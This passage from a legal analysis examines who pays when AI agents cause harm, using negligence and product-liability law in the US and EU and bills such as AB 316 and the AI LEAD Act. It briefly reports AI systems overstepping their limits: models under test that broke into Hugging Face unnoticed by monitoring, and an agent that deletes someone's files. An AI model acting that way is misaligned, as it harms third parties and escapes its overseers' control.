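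The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) is narrower still. It recommends that states not be allowed to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". Here "third party" means someone who misuses the AI, not a bystander it hurts. The provision would protect a developer if a fraudster used its agent to rob people, but not if the agent made its own mistake while doing something lawful for an honest user. It would not have protected OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, because no outsider had misused the models. The framework would also let states keep enforcing general laws against developers, probably including ordinary negligence law. Its warning against "open-ended liability" appears in the part about protecting children. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*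 finds support in the framework for requiring developers to design their products safely.

Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) notes that even this much requires Congress to act, and Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) expected anything like it to be extremely hard to pass. Critics compare federal limits on state AI laws to Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online platforms from claims over what their users post. Tech Policy Press' *A New Section 230* blames that law for encouraging toxic content. The comparison fits misuse better than an agent's own mistakes. Someone defamed online can at least sue the person who wrote the post, but when an agent misjudges a boundary, there may be no such wrongdoer to sue.

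Haykel discusses a narrower shield, under which a certified developer would be immune from claims by its own customers, but outsiders could still bring claims against it. This seems much easier to defend than the broader versions, because only people who chose the product would lose their claims.

### The two cases

Suppose the firm in the file case used its agent as a beta under Anthropic's business terms. The contractor never accepted those terms and can sue both the firm and the developer. If the contractor wins $40,000 from the firm, the firm can recover at most $1,000 from the developer. If the contractor wins against the developer, the developer can try to recover the money from the firm, since the claim arguably concerns data that the firm put in. The firm pays nearly everything either way. That is reasonable between the two companies, because the firm chose an unfinished agent and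 knew whose files were in the folder, but it doesn't justify leaving the contractor unpaid. Neither the RISE Act nor the White House proposal would protect the developer, because no licensed professional was serving a client and nobody used the agent to break the law.

In the robot case, the delivery business accepted the risks of a trial and can split the cost with the developer as their contract provides. The pedestrian did not accept those risks. She may have known that robots were using the pavement, but not that they would ignore a custom everyone else followed. A court might still reduce her award because she didn't look, and in Alabama she could lose it altogether. A sandbox might exempt the robot from needing a permit, but it would not normally affect her claim. A defence like the one in SB 813 could defeat her claim against a certified developer, leaving her to pursue the delivery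 business. The public would get little in return, because the developer adds the driveway only to its own map, and a competitor's robot could still hit someone there.

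## The view that developers should pay only when they were careless

A liability shield like the RISE Act would protect some developers even when they were careless. Negligence, the rule that already governs most accidents, offers no such protection, but it makes developers pay only for harm their carelessness caused.

### The rule courts already use

Negligence law already covers AI without a new statute. California's civil code makes everyone responsible for injuries that result from their lack of "ordinary care or skill", including companies that build agents. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI, gives the usual argument for the rule, which is that companies have a financial reason to invest in safety if they may have to pay for careless design, testing or deployment. Negligence law also doesn't hold a developer liable if it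 did everything it reasonably could, so the company can release a new kind of agent without having to pay for every unexpected harm. This helps small firms that could not survive one large award.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Injured people would then have to show that a company was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo concedes that negligence is harder to show while standards of reasonable practice are still forming, but he thinks liability for it can push companies to test better, as it has in computer security.

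A developer can't always defend itself by showing that its competitors take the same precautions. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners didn't supply them. A court could similarly decide that every AI company tests too little.

English law has much the same starting position. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that explains how existing law applies to new technology, published a draft statement on AI harms that was open for consultation until February 2026 and does not bind the courts. According to Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts*, the taskforce concluded that people who develop, deploy or operate AI are generally not liable for the harm it causes unless they were negligent. The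 main exception is product liability for physical harm.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, who used to lead AI policy at the White House, prefer existing liability law to new rules, as Eastland reports. Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). He has also ruled out a "liability shield" for AI labs and called the Hugging Face break-in the responsibility of OpenAI's management, according to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026).

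Taken literally, Bessent's remark to Congress describes something stricter than existing law. A developer that is liable for whatever it builds pays even for accidents it could not have prevented, and if Calo is right, current law will seldom require that. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, agrees that AI companies should be liable but objects to the other half of the position, that liability counts against regulation. Regulation could even make negligence claims easier, because a court could check whether a developer ran the tests a rule requires. Eastland notes that few precedents now show how careful AI companies have to be. Senate negotiators were working on a statutory duty of care in September, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, but it concerned catastrophic risks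 and would hardly help a court decide how an agent should treat a shared folder.

### What the injured person has to prove

A negligence claim requires duty, breach, causation and damage. In the robot case, the pedestrian should find it easy to show that the developer owed her a duty of care, because anyone who creates a risk of physical injury generally owes care to the people at risk. She would then have to show that the developer breached that duty, perhaps by letting robots pass hidden driveways too fast to stop. For causation, she would need to show that a slower robot would not have hit her. Her broken wrist is plainly damage that the law compensates.

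The hardest step is often breach. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard, Judge Learned Hand proposed a test that lawyers now call the Hand formula. A precaution is owed when its burden, B, is less than the probability of the loss, P, times the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L.

Suppose in the file case that asking before each deletion costs $0.50 of an employee's time, and each deletion has a 0.1% chance of destroying work worth $40,000. The expected loss per deletion is $40, 80 times the cost of asking, so leaving out the question is careless. It would be careless even if employees approved 19 out of 20 dangerous deletions without looking, because asking would still prevent $2 of expected loss per deletion.

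A developer that sold an agent with no way to ask questions would probably be at fault. If the agent asked by default and the firm turned the questions off, the firm would be mainly at fault. If the agent asked and the employee carelessly approved the deletion, the contractor could still claim against the firm, since employers can be liable for their employees' negligence, which the UK taskforce says includes careless use of AI.

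Courts rarely do this calculation so explicitly, and the parties would argue about P. The developer might put it at one in a million, arguing that outsiders keep their only copies in very few of the thousands of shared folders its agents tidy. The expected loss would then be four cents, too little to make the question worth asking. The firm knew about the contractor, so it could not use such a low figure.

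### A probability nobody could estimate

In a variation of the file case, the agent leaves the contractor's documents alone and clears only a cache, a folder of temporary files that programs normally treat as disposable. But the contractor uses an obscure program that keeps its only copy of finished work there. Neither the firm nor the developer had heard of a program doing this, so nobody could have said whether the chance of losing $40,000 was one in a thousand or one in ten billion.

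Without P, the formula can't be applied. The contractor's lawyer could argue that a $0.50 question is worth asking whenever the chance of the loss exceeds one in 80,000, and that nobody could be sure it was lower. But the same argument applies to any step the agent takes. Asking at each of 50 steps would cost $25 a task, and an agent that guarded against every imaginable accident would be nearly useless. Courts avoid this result by requiring precautions only against harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. If the loss of the cache was unforeseeable, nobody was careless, and the contractor bears the $40,000 loss. How many real breaches are this hard to foresee is a separate, factual question.

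A second contractor who lost work in the same way would have a better claim than the first, because the developer could have learned from the earlier loss. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), argues that only the first organisation whose agents hacked someone can say it didn't know they could. Kajunju was discussing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, which requires prosecutors to prove knowledge or intent. The argument is easier to make in a negligence claim, where it is enough that the developer should have known.

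Negligence therefore tends to compensate people harmed at a boundary only after someone else has already been harmed there. In the earlier example of 1,000 copies of an agent with 20 boundaries to learn, copies that share lessons perfectly commit 20 breaches, each the first of its kind. If none was foreseeable, the victims bear the entire $100,000. If each copy learns alone, all but 20 of the roughly 19,900 breaches repeat an earlier one. A developer that knew about the first breaches and could cheaply have passed on the lessons might owe nearly all of the $99 million. This liability gives the developer a strong reason to share what its agents learn. It might also tempt the developer not to look for breaches, though a court can hold it responsible for what a reasonable developer would have found.

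### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a more general version of the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could know how it would behave and had some control over it. But a machine that learns after it leaves the factory may behave in ways that its maker never programmed and its operator never chose. Matthias argued that the manufacturer or operator "is in principle not capable of predicting the future machine behaviour" (quoted in Mukherjee and Chang, *Operational Agency*, 2026), so the machine can do harm without anyone being at fault.

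Mukherjee and Chang think the gap widens when agents create other agents. In their example, a user asks for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several others that copy protected material on a large scale. The user gave a lawful, general instruction, and the developer sold a tool with many legitimate uses.

One reply is that people still decide when to release a system, what access to give it, how closely to monitor it and how quickly to correct it. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to look beyond the AI's behaviour to these choices, and to treat its safety architecture as a proxy for the care its makers took. For example, an agent could keep everything it clears in a recycle bin for 30 days before erasing it. That would have saved the work in the cache even though nobody knew it was there. A developer can be careless for leaving out a general precaution like this, even if it couldn't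 have foreseen the particular accident.

The gap may also be narrower for current agents than for the machines Matthias had in mind. Most of today's agents learn through written notes, which people can read and correct, while the model stays fixed. But a fixed model can still surprise its developer in a new situation.

Critics can argue that a developer is careless if it releases an agent knowing that it can't predict what the agent will do. That argument works only if the release was expected to do more harm than good. Cancelling the trial in the earlier example would give up $560,000 in profit and lessons to prevent $100,000 of harm, so going ahead is reasonable under the Hand formula. If the developer also took every precaution worth its cost, the people hurt by the trial receive no compensation, even if the developer predicted the total harm exactly.

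I think this is a more serious problem for negligence than Matthias's, because better prediction doesn't solve it. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Defenders can answer that the law already doesn't hold careful drivers liable when they injure someone. But drivers expose one another to similar risks, whereas the pedestrian in the robot case doesn't expose anyone else to risk from robots.

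### What California's AB 316 rules out

California has dealt with one version of the gap through AB 316, the law LASST cites in its suit against OpenAI. The law bars both makers and users of an AI from arguing that the AI acted on its own, so it also covers the firm in the file case. It passed its final Assembly vote 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

California Civil Code section 1714.46, added by AB 316, bars a developer from arguing that the agent did the damage and the company did not. Defendants keep every other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and may show that someone else was partly at fault. A developer can therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. That defence would defeat the contractor's claim over the cache, so AB 316 leaves Matthias's gap open.

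This part of the statute addresses an objection from two business groups, Technet and the California Chamber of Commerce. They feared that an earlier version would exclude any evidence about an AI system, even evidence about causation or other people's fault. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments of September 2, 2025 clarified the bill's effect on defences and evidence.

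The autonomy defence had not been much of an obstacle anyway. The Senate committee knew of no defendant that had used it successfully. Air Canada tried a similar defence after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount once he had flown. It called the chatbot a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

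### Losses that are only financial

A victim can prove carelessness and still lose the case if the damage is purely financial. Under the economic loss rule, US negligence law generally does not compensate people who lose money without suffering injury or property damage. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), for example, California's supreme court rejected negligence claims from businesses that had lost income when a gas leak drove residents away. Courts worry about how far liability would extend, because one careless act can cause financial losses to a great many people.

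English law has a similar limit. According to Pinsent Masons' summary of the UK taskforce's draft, nobody is liable for economic harm without a "special relationship" in which one party voluntarily assumed responsibility to the other. That relationship is usually a contract.

In the file case, the contractor has a contract with the firm but has never dealt with the developer, so the claim against the developer may depend on whether deleted files count as damaged property. Courts have not settled this. If the files do count, the contractor is in the same position as someone whose paper drawings the agent had burned. Otherwise, the developer may owe nothing, however careless it was. The pedestrian can claim for her wrist and for her lost wages, because the wages follow from a physical injury.

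The rule could exclude much of the harm that agents cause, because many agents work with files, accounts and money. PocketOS lost data, Geoffrey Fowler lost $31.43, and the Philadelphia police lost staff time, but none of them suffered a physical injury.

### Proof when the developer holds the logs

The injured person also has to find out what happened. Even Hugging Face, which has its own security staff, needed OpenAI to tell it who had broken in. The contractor may see only an empty folder, while the firm or the developer holds the records of what the agent read, considered and deleted. In a US lawsuit the contractor can demand those records, but paying an expert to interpret them could use up much of a $40,000 claim. The UK taskforce expects that courts may need expert evidence on causation because AI systems are opaque.

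Courts can sometimes infer fault without looking inside the system. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, the incident itself may be enough to establish fault. This works because everyone knows what a red light means. The inference is much weaker for an unstated boundary, since passing a driveway at normal speed doesn't look careless to someone who doesn't know the local custom. The pedestrian would need to know whether the developer had received reports of near misses at other hidden driveways, and those reports would be in the developer's files.

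Two bills in Congress would improve the records. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced in September 2026, would have federal agencies write security standards that include tamper-proof logs and records linking each agent to its developer, according to Forkast. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) identifies as S. 5051, deals with agents that act for users online. According to a summary of a draft from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), these agents would have to keep real-time records and give them to the user. The agents would also have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and respect the user's "reasonable expectations", which would cover some unstated boundaries. But the records would go to the user, who could also have them deleted in advance, so they might not help an outsider such as the contractor.

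### The Hawley-Murphy bill

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the obvious law to use when an agent breaks into a computer, but prosecutors would have to prove that a person knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not rely on the Act in its current form for these hacks. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, similarly warned that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that the law might hold nobody liable.

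Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, that would make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place, and an operator would be liable for knowingly letting an agent cause hacking damage recklessly (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*).

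Before the bill came out, Hawley said it was aimed at "reckless" design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, which is harder to prove than carelessness. The test for developers in 葉's account is closer to negligence, which is a low threshold for a crime. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

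If the bill had applied to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could hardly have denied knowing that its models might hack, since it was testing them on hacking. The dispute would have been about whether its safeguards were reasonable, and its monitoring system's failure to cover the test would have been important evidence. Hugging Face might also have avoided the economic loss rule, because it would have sued under a statute rather than ordinary negligence law. The bill would not help the contractor or the pedestrian, because the office agent had permission to use the folder and the robot did not break into anything.

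Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that the common law is flexible enough to apply old liability principles to new situations. But he recommended strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious physical injury (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*).

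## The view that a learning AI is a product and its maker pays for defects

Under product liability, an injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless, which is the hardest step in a negligence claim. If a defect caused the harm, the maker is liable, however careful it was.

### Why the maker should pay

The best-known American statement of the argument is Justice Roger Traynor's concurrence in *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944). California's supreme court upheld an award to a waitress who was hurt when a soda bottle burst in her hand. The majority inferred that the bottler had been negligent, but Traynor thought she shouldn't have needed to show negligence. He argued that a manufacturer can anticipate hazards and guard against them, while the person hurt seldom knows how the product was made. The manufacturer can also insure against injuries and recover the cost through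 its prices. The court adopted Traynor's rule in 1963 and, in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), extended it to bystanders, who have even less chance than buyers to inspect a product.

The argument applies quite well to AI agents. The developer earns money from every copy, decides how readily the agent deletes things, and can cover the harm by charging every customer a little more ($1 a task in the earlier example). A developer that pays for defects also has a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought to require. Under negligence, a developer whose present method already counts as reasonable saves nothing in damages by inventing a safer way to delete files. The European Union's new law on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), rests on similar reasoning. According to its preamble, liability without fault is the only adequate way to share the risks of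 modern production fairly.

The objection that careful customers would pay for careless ones applies here too, but developers could reduce the problem by charging less to customers who keep backups. A harder objection to answer is that the firm in the file case, not the developer, knew whose files were in the folder.

### Whether not knowing a limit is a defect

An agent can work exactly as its developer intended and still cross an unstated boundary, so it isn't obvious that the product was defective. Whether it counts as defective depends largely on how a lawyer describes the flaw.

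In the variation on the file case, the contractor's obscure program kept the only copy of finished work in a cache. If the alleged flaw is that the agent didn't know about this program, the claim looks weak, because no agent can know about every program. But the contractor could say the flaw is that the agent permanently deletes things without finding out whether anyone needs them, which is a design choice the developer could have made differently. Similarly, the robot's alleged flaw could be that it didn't know one street's custom, or that it passes exits at full speed when it can't see into them.

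Critics of the broader description can reply that if every breach reveals a defect, "defective" means only "harmful", and a new human assistant who deleted the same cache would be defective too. A more workable test is how well the product limits the damage when it crosses a boundary it hasn't learned. An agent that keeps deleted files for 30 days, or a robot that slows down wherever its view is blocked, will still cross such boundaries but will do less damage. This test resembles the Hand formula, but it judges the product and not the company's conduct, so a developer that tested carefully and missed the flaw still has to pay.

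### Software and learning in the EU directive

The new directive replaces one from 1985 that left it unclear whether software was a product. Article 4 now lists software as a product, and the preamble includes AI systems and software that customers use through the cloud. Developers count as manufacturers, and so does a company that puts its own brand on someone else's agent. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity.

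A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the preamble, the test is objective, based on what the public at large may expect, and a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A developer therefore can't escape liability by warning that its beta agent makes mistakes.

Courts must also consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product. The wording isn't limited to changes in a model's weights, so it probably also covers an agent that learns through saved notes. The preamble states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". This is the strongest support in the European Union's text for making developers pay for harms an AI causes while learning unstated boundaries. But a preamble only guides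 the interpretation of the articles, which still require a defect. An ability to learn is one of several circumstances courts consider, and it doesn't automatically make a product defective.

Under the older approach, a manufacturer could often defend itself by showing that the flaw arose after it released the product. That defence still exists, but not for flaws caused by software, updates, missing safety updates or substantial modifications that remain within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, so the developer of a cloud-based agent may never lose it. If an agent becomes unsafe in its third month because of an update or its developer's learning software, the developer can't avoid liability by proving that the agent was safe at release. However, fixing a product doesn't by itself show that the earlier version was defective, so the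 pedestrian could not win just by showing that the developer later added the driveway to its map.

### Help with proof

The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and to present it in a form that is easy to understand. In the robot case, the evidence could include reports of near misses at other hidden driveways. If the company fails to disclose the required evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

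The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. Neither presumption will help much with unstated boundaries, because there may be no rule about the boundary, and a robot that passes a driveway at its normal speed isn't obviously malfunctioning.

A further presumption, which could matter more, applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and the claimant can show that proof is difficult without explaining how the AI works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. They make proof easier when the developer holds the logs, but whether the public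 was entitled to expect the agent to respect a particular limit is a judgement that neither the presumptions nor more logs can settle.

### What damage the directive covers

Only natural persons, not companies, can recover under the directive. They can claim for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for some damage to property and data, depending on how they used the property or data.

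| What was damaged | Private use only | Private and work use | Work use only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical property | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Data | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Under the old rules, makers did not have to pay for the first €500 of property damage. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the new rules drop that deduction. But they still don't cover financial losses that occur without any covered damage. *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026) cites JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The directive would not shift those losses to the bank, even if the agent were defective.

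Compensation for lost private data may also be limited. If an agent deletes a family's photographs, the directive covers the material loss, such as the cost of recovering the files. There may be no material loss if the family can restore them from a free backup. If recovery is impossible and the photographs had no market value, the loss is mainly emotional, and national law determines whether the family is compensated for it.

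A company can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person for damage the directive covers, so the caps of $240 and $120 on a $20 subscription would fail against such a claim. Anthropic's consumer indemnity is harder to assess, because it determines who bears the cost after the stranger has won. The directive doesn't clearly ban such a clause, though other consumer law might prevent Anthropic from enforcing it.

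### Defects that nobody could have discovered

The development-risk defence could bring back much of negligence's difficulty with first victims. The manufacturer has to prove that the most advanced accessible scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. This test is objective, so it doesn't matter whether the developer actually had that knowledge. It also covers the whole period in which the product remained within the manufacturer's control, so a developer that can still update its agent can't rely only on what people knew at launch.

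The EU's Court of Justice dealt with the accessibility of knowledge in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997). Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, who advised the court, gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes only in a local Chinese-language journal. A European manufacturer could hardly be expected to know of the findings. A robot developer might make the same argument about a custom known only to the residents of one street, but it isn't clear that such a custom is scientific or technical knowledge.

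The more important dispute is again about how to describe the defect. In a 1995 case about a reusable mineral water bottle that exploded because of a tiny crack, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the development-risk defence. Even assuming that no test could have found the crack, the court reasoned, bottlers already knew that reusable bottles could have such cracks. Developers similarly know that their agents will cross some boundaries, even if they can't say which ones. The defence should usually fail if courts follow the German reasoning, but it could succeed against the first victim at each boundary if they treat every unknown boundary as a separate defect. In the example of copies that share their lessons perfectly, that would leave all 20 victims unpaid, as negligence might.

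EU countries can also remove the defence. The directive lets them keep older national rules that do so, or introduce new ones for specific types of product if the rules are proportionate and justified by a public interest. They must notify the European Commission of a new rule and may have to wait six months before adopting it. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will keep its general exclusion of the defence, Hungary limits it for medicines used as instructed, and Germany retains it except for genetically engineered products. A country could therefore try to abolish the defence for AI agents alone, although the directive otherwise requires EU countries to have the same rules.

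### Trial releases and laboratory tests

A trial release normally counts as placing a product on the market, which a company does when it first supplies the product for use in the EU in the course of business, even for free. An office agent offered as a free beta meets that description. A company that tries out its own robots without supplying them to anyone may still have put them into service, which means using a product commercially for the first time before it has been placed on the market. The definition of a manufacturer includes companies that make products for their own use.

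Liability for harm during laboratory tests is less certain, because a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Two rulings under the old directive support different answers. In *Veedfald* (2001), a Danish hospital made a fluid for flushing donor kidneys and used it on its own premises, where a defect in the fluid ruined a kidney. The Court of Justice held that the hospital could not avoid liability by arguing that the fluid had never left its control. But in *O'Byrne* (2006), the Court described a product as entering circulation when it leaves the manufacturing process and enters a marketing process. A developer could argue that a model under test is still in the manufacturing process.

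OpenAI might make that argument about the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and could add that the test wasn't the models' first commercial use in the EU. Hugging Face would have no claim under the directive anyway, because it is a company. The EU's AI Act has its own rules on testing, but they do not settle this question.

### The pedestrian and the contractor

Suppose the robot case happens in an EU town after the new rules apply. The pedestrian's broken wrist is a covered injury, and her claim can include lost wages. The robot is a product, and being in a trial run doesn't exempt it. The argument that the robot ignored the street's custom is her weakest, because the public at large doesn't know the custom. A better argument is that people are entitled to expect a robot on a pavement to slow down at an exit it can't see into. The developer could reply that people leaving a driveway should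 look, and that slowing at every hedge would make deliveries impractical.

A woman hit by a delivery robot as she walked out of a hidden driveway has a good chance of winning compensation under the directive if the robot could have slowed down with little downside. Her claim would be against the developer, and also against the delivery business if it put its own brand on the robot. The development-risk defence would probably fail, since everyone knows that people walk out of hidden driveways. A court could still reduce her award because she didn't look. If the robot had been moving slowly and sounding a warning when it hit her, a court might find no defect, and she would get nothing under the directive.

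The contractor in the file case almost certainly can't use the directive. Article 6 covers the destruction of data only if they "are not used for professional purposes", and these were work files. Some private use wouldn't change this, because the preamble excludes professional data "even if not exclusively so". Treating the files as property wouldn't help either, since the directive also excludes property used only for work. If the contractor trades through a company, there is also no injured natural person, which the directive requires. So it doesn't matter whether the agent was defective or whether its developer could have discovered the flaw.

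The contractor keeps any claim under contract or national negligence law. A family photograph in the same folder might be covered even though the $40,000 worth of work is not. The directive excludes professional data on the grounds that allowing such claims could lead to too many lawsuits. This practical reason doesn't support the idea that contractors are better able to bear the loss of their files.

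### The start date and national laws

The new rules apply from 9 December 2026 to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December. The original text applied them to products released "after 9 December" and kept the old directive only for products released before that date, so neither directive covered a product released on 9 December. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) corrected the error in May.

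The product's release date determines whether the old or new rules apply. An agent released in November 2026 generally stays under the old rules even if it deletes someone's photographs in 2027. But the preamble treats a substantially modified product as a new one, whether the change comes from an update or from an AI system's continuous learning. Unless product safety law sets another threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a hazard, increases a hazard or changes the nature of a hazard. An update that lets a document-sorting agent spend money might qualify, but a saved note about one folder wouldn't. It is unclear whether each new subscription to the same online agent counts as a new product.

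Member states must write the directive into national law, and many are late. In about August 2026, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 that had drafts, seven that had taken only first steps, and five that had made no publicly known progress (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany has since passed its law, which applies from 9 December. Austria published a draft in October, but Januschewsky found on 4 December that its government had still not sent a bill to parliament.

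The delay matters because an injured person generally can't sue a private company directly under an EU directive. National courts must interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a person who suffers a loss because of the delay may be able to claim against the state. An Austrian court could perhaps read the word "product" to include software, but it would find it harder to create a new right to compensation for deleted photographs.

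### The AI Liability Directive that the EU withdrew

The European Commission had proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. It would not have made developers pay without fault, but it would have helped claimants recover losses that the product rules exclude, perhaps including the contractor's, if national law already allowed compensation for them.

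The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). In an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament, the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer has to pay. The Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari answered that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

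The new product rules already do much of what van Sparrentak wants for physical injuries caused by defective AI products. The remaining dispute is mostly about companies, work data, purely financial losses and tests before release. Van Sparrentak has asked for a law that covers testing and development, and Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents have intensified the debate over responsibility at that stage. Kokalari's answer doesn't address this point, because the AI Act mainly sets obligations for companies and gives injured people no general right to damages.

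### Design, warnings and experimental products in the United States

American product liability law comes mainly from state courts, which often follow the Restatements, influential summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The 1998 Restatement recognises manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked bottle. This category rarely fits software, since every copy is the same.

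Under the 1998 Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. This test is close to negligence. In the file case, the contractor could propose the 30-day recycle bin as the alternative, since the developer could foresee that an agent would sometimes delete things people needed. California law is more favorable to claimants. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), they can also win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and if they show that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

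A failure-to-warn claim is less useful when the boundary is unstated. A developer can't warn about a custom it has never heard of, and a customer learns little about what to do from a general warning that the agent may cross unknown limits. Such a warning also never reaches the pedestrian. Under the Restatement, a maker can't substitute a warning for a safer design it could reasonably have adopted.

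The closest American precedent for excusing a learning product is comment k, a note in the Restatement of 1965 on "unavoidably unsafe products". Its main example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which could have serious side effects but protected against a fatal disease. The comment also covers new and experimental drugs whose safety nobody can yet guarantee, provided that existing experience justifies selling them. A seller that prepares the product properly and gives suitable warnings avoids strict liability but can still be liable for negligence.

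Comment k applies to products that nobody can make safe for their ordinary use, and courts have used it mainly for drugs, vaccines and medical devices. A developer could compare its early agent to an experimental drug, because both may need real use before anyone knows all their dangers, but the developer can often make the agent much safer by having it ask questions or keep copies. A patient also stands to benefit from the drug and can receive a warning through a doctor, while the pedestrian took no part in the robot's trial. Comment k is therefore a better defense against claims by a developer's own customers than against claims by third parties.

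### Whether American courts treat AI as a product

American courts have traditionally applied product liability to physical objects. The robot plainly qualifies. A Florida jury found Tesla's driver-assistance system defective in 2025. An office agent is harder to classify. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the contents of a mushroom guide were not a product, after readers who relied on it became seriously ill. The court suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be different. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court held that an algorithm for assessing the risk of releasing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law.

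A more recent ruling favours claimants. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot over her son's death. Judge Anne Conway allowed product liability claims to proceed insofar as they concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the app was defective, and a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts. Still, the distinction should help people whose files an agent deletes, because their complaint is about an action the software took and has little to do with any idea it expressed.

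### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would remove this uncertainty by classifying AI systems as products nationwide. It would let people sue a developer that failed to take reasonable care over an AI system's design or warnings, or that broke an express promise about the system. They could also sue over a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous, without proving carelessness. The design and warning claims largely restate negligence, so the defect claim would make the most difference to someone harmed when an AI crosses an unstated boundary.

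Under the bill, a deployer would be liable as a developer if it caused the harm by substantially modifying the system or intentionally misusing it. The firm in the file case did neither by asking its agent to tidy a folder. Even if it had turned off the agent's questions, it could argue that using a setting the developer supplied is not a substantial modification. The contractor would then have to claim against the developer under the bill, or against the firm under ordinary negligence law.

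The bill would also stop developers from using their contracts with deployers to waive rights or unreasonably limit liability for harm. A court might decide that Anthropic's $1,000 limit for a beta is unreasonable when the agent destroyed $40,000 worth of work. The firm could then pass more of the loss to the developer.

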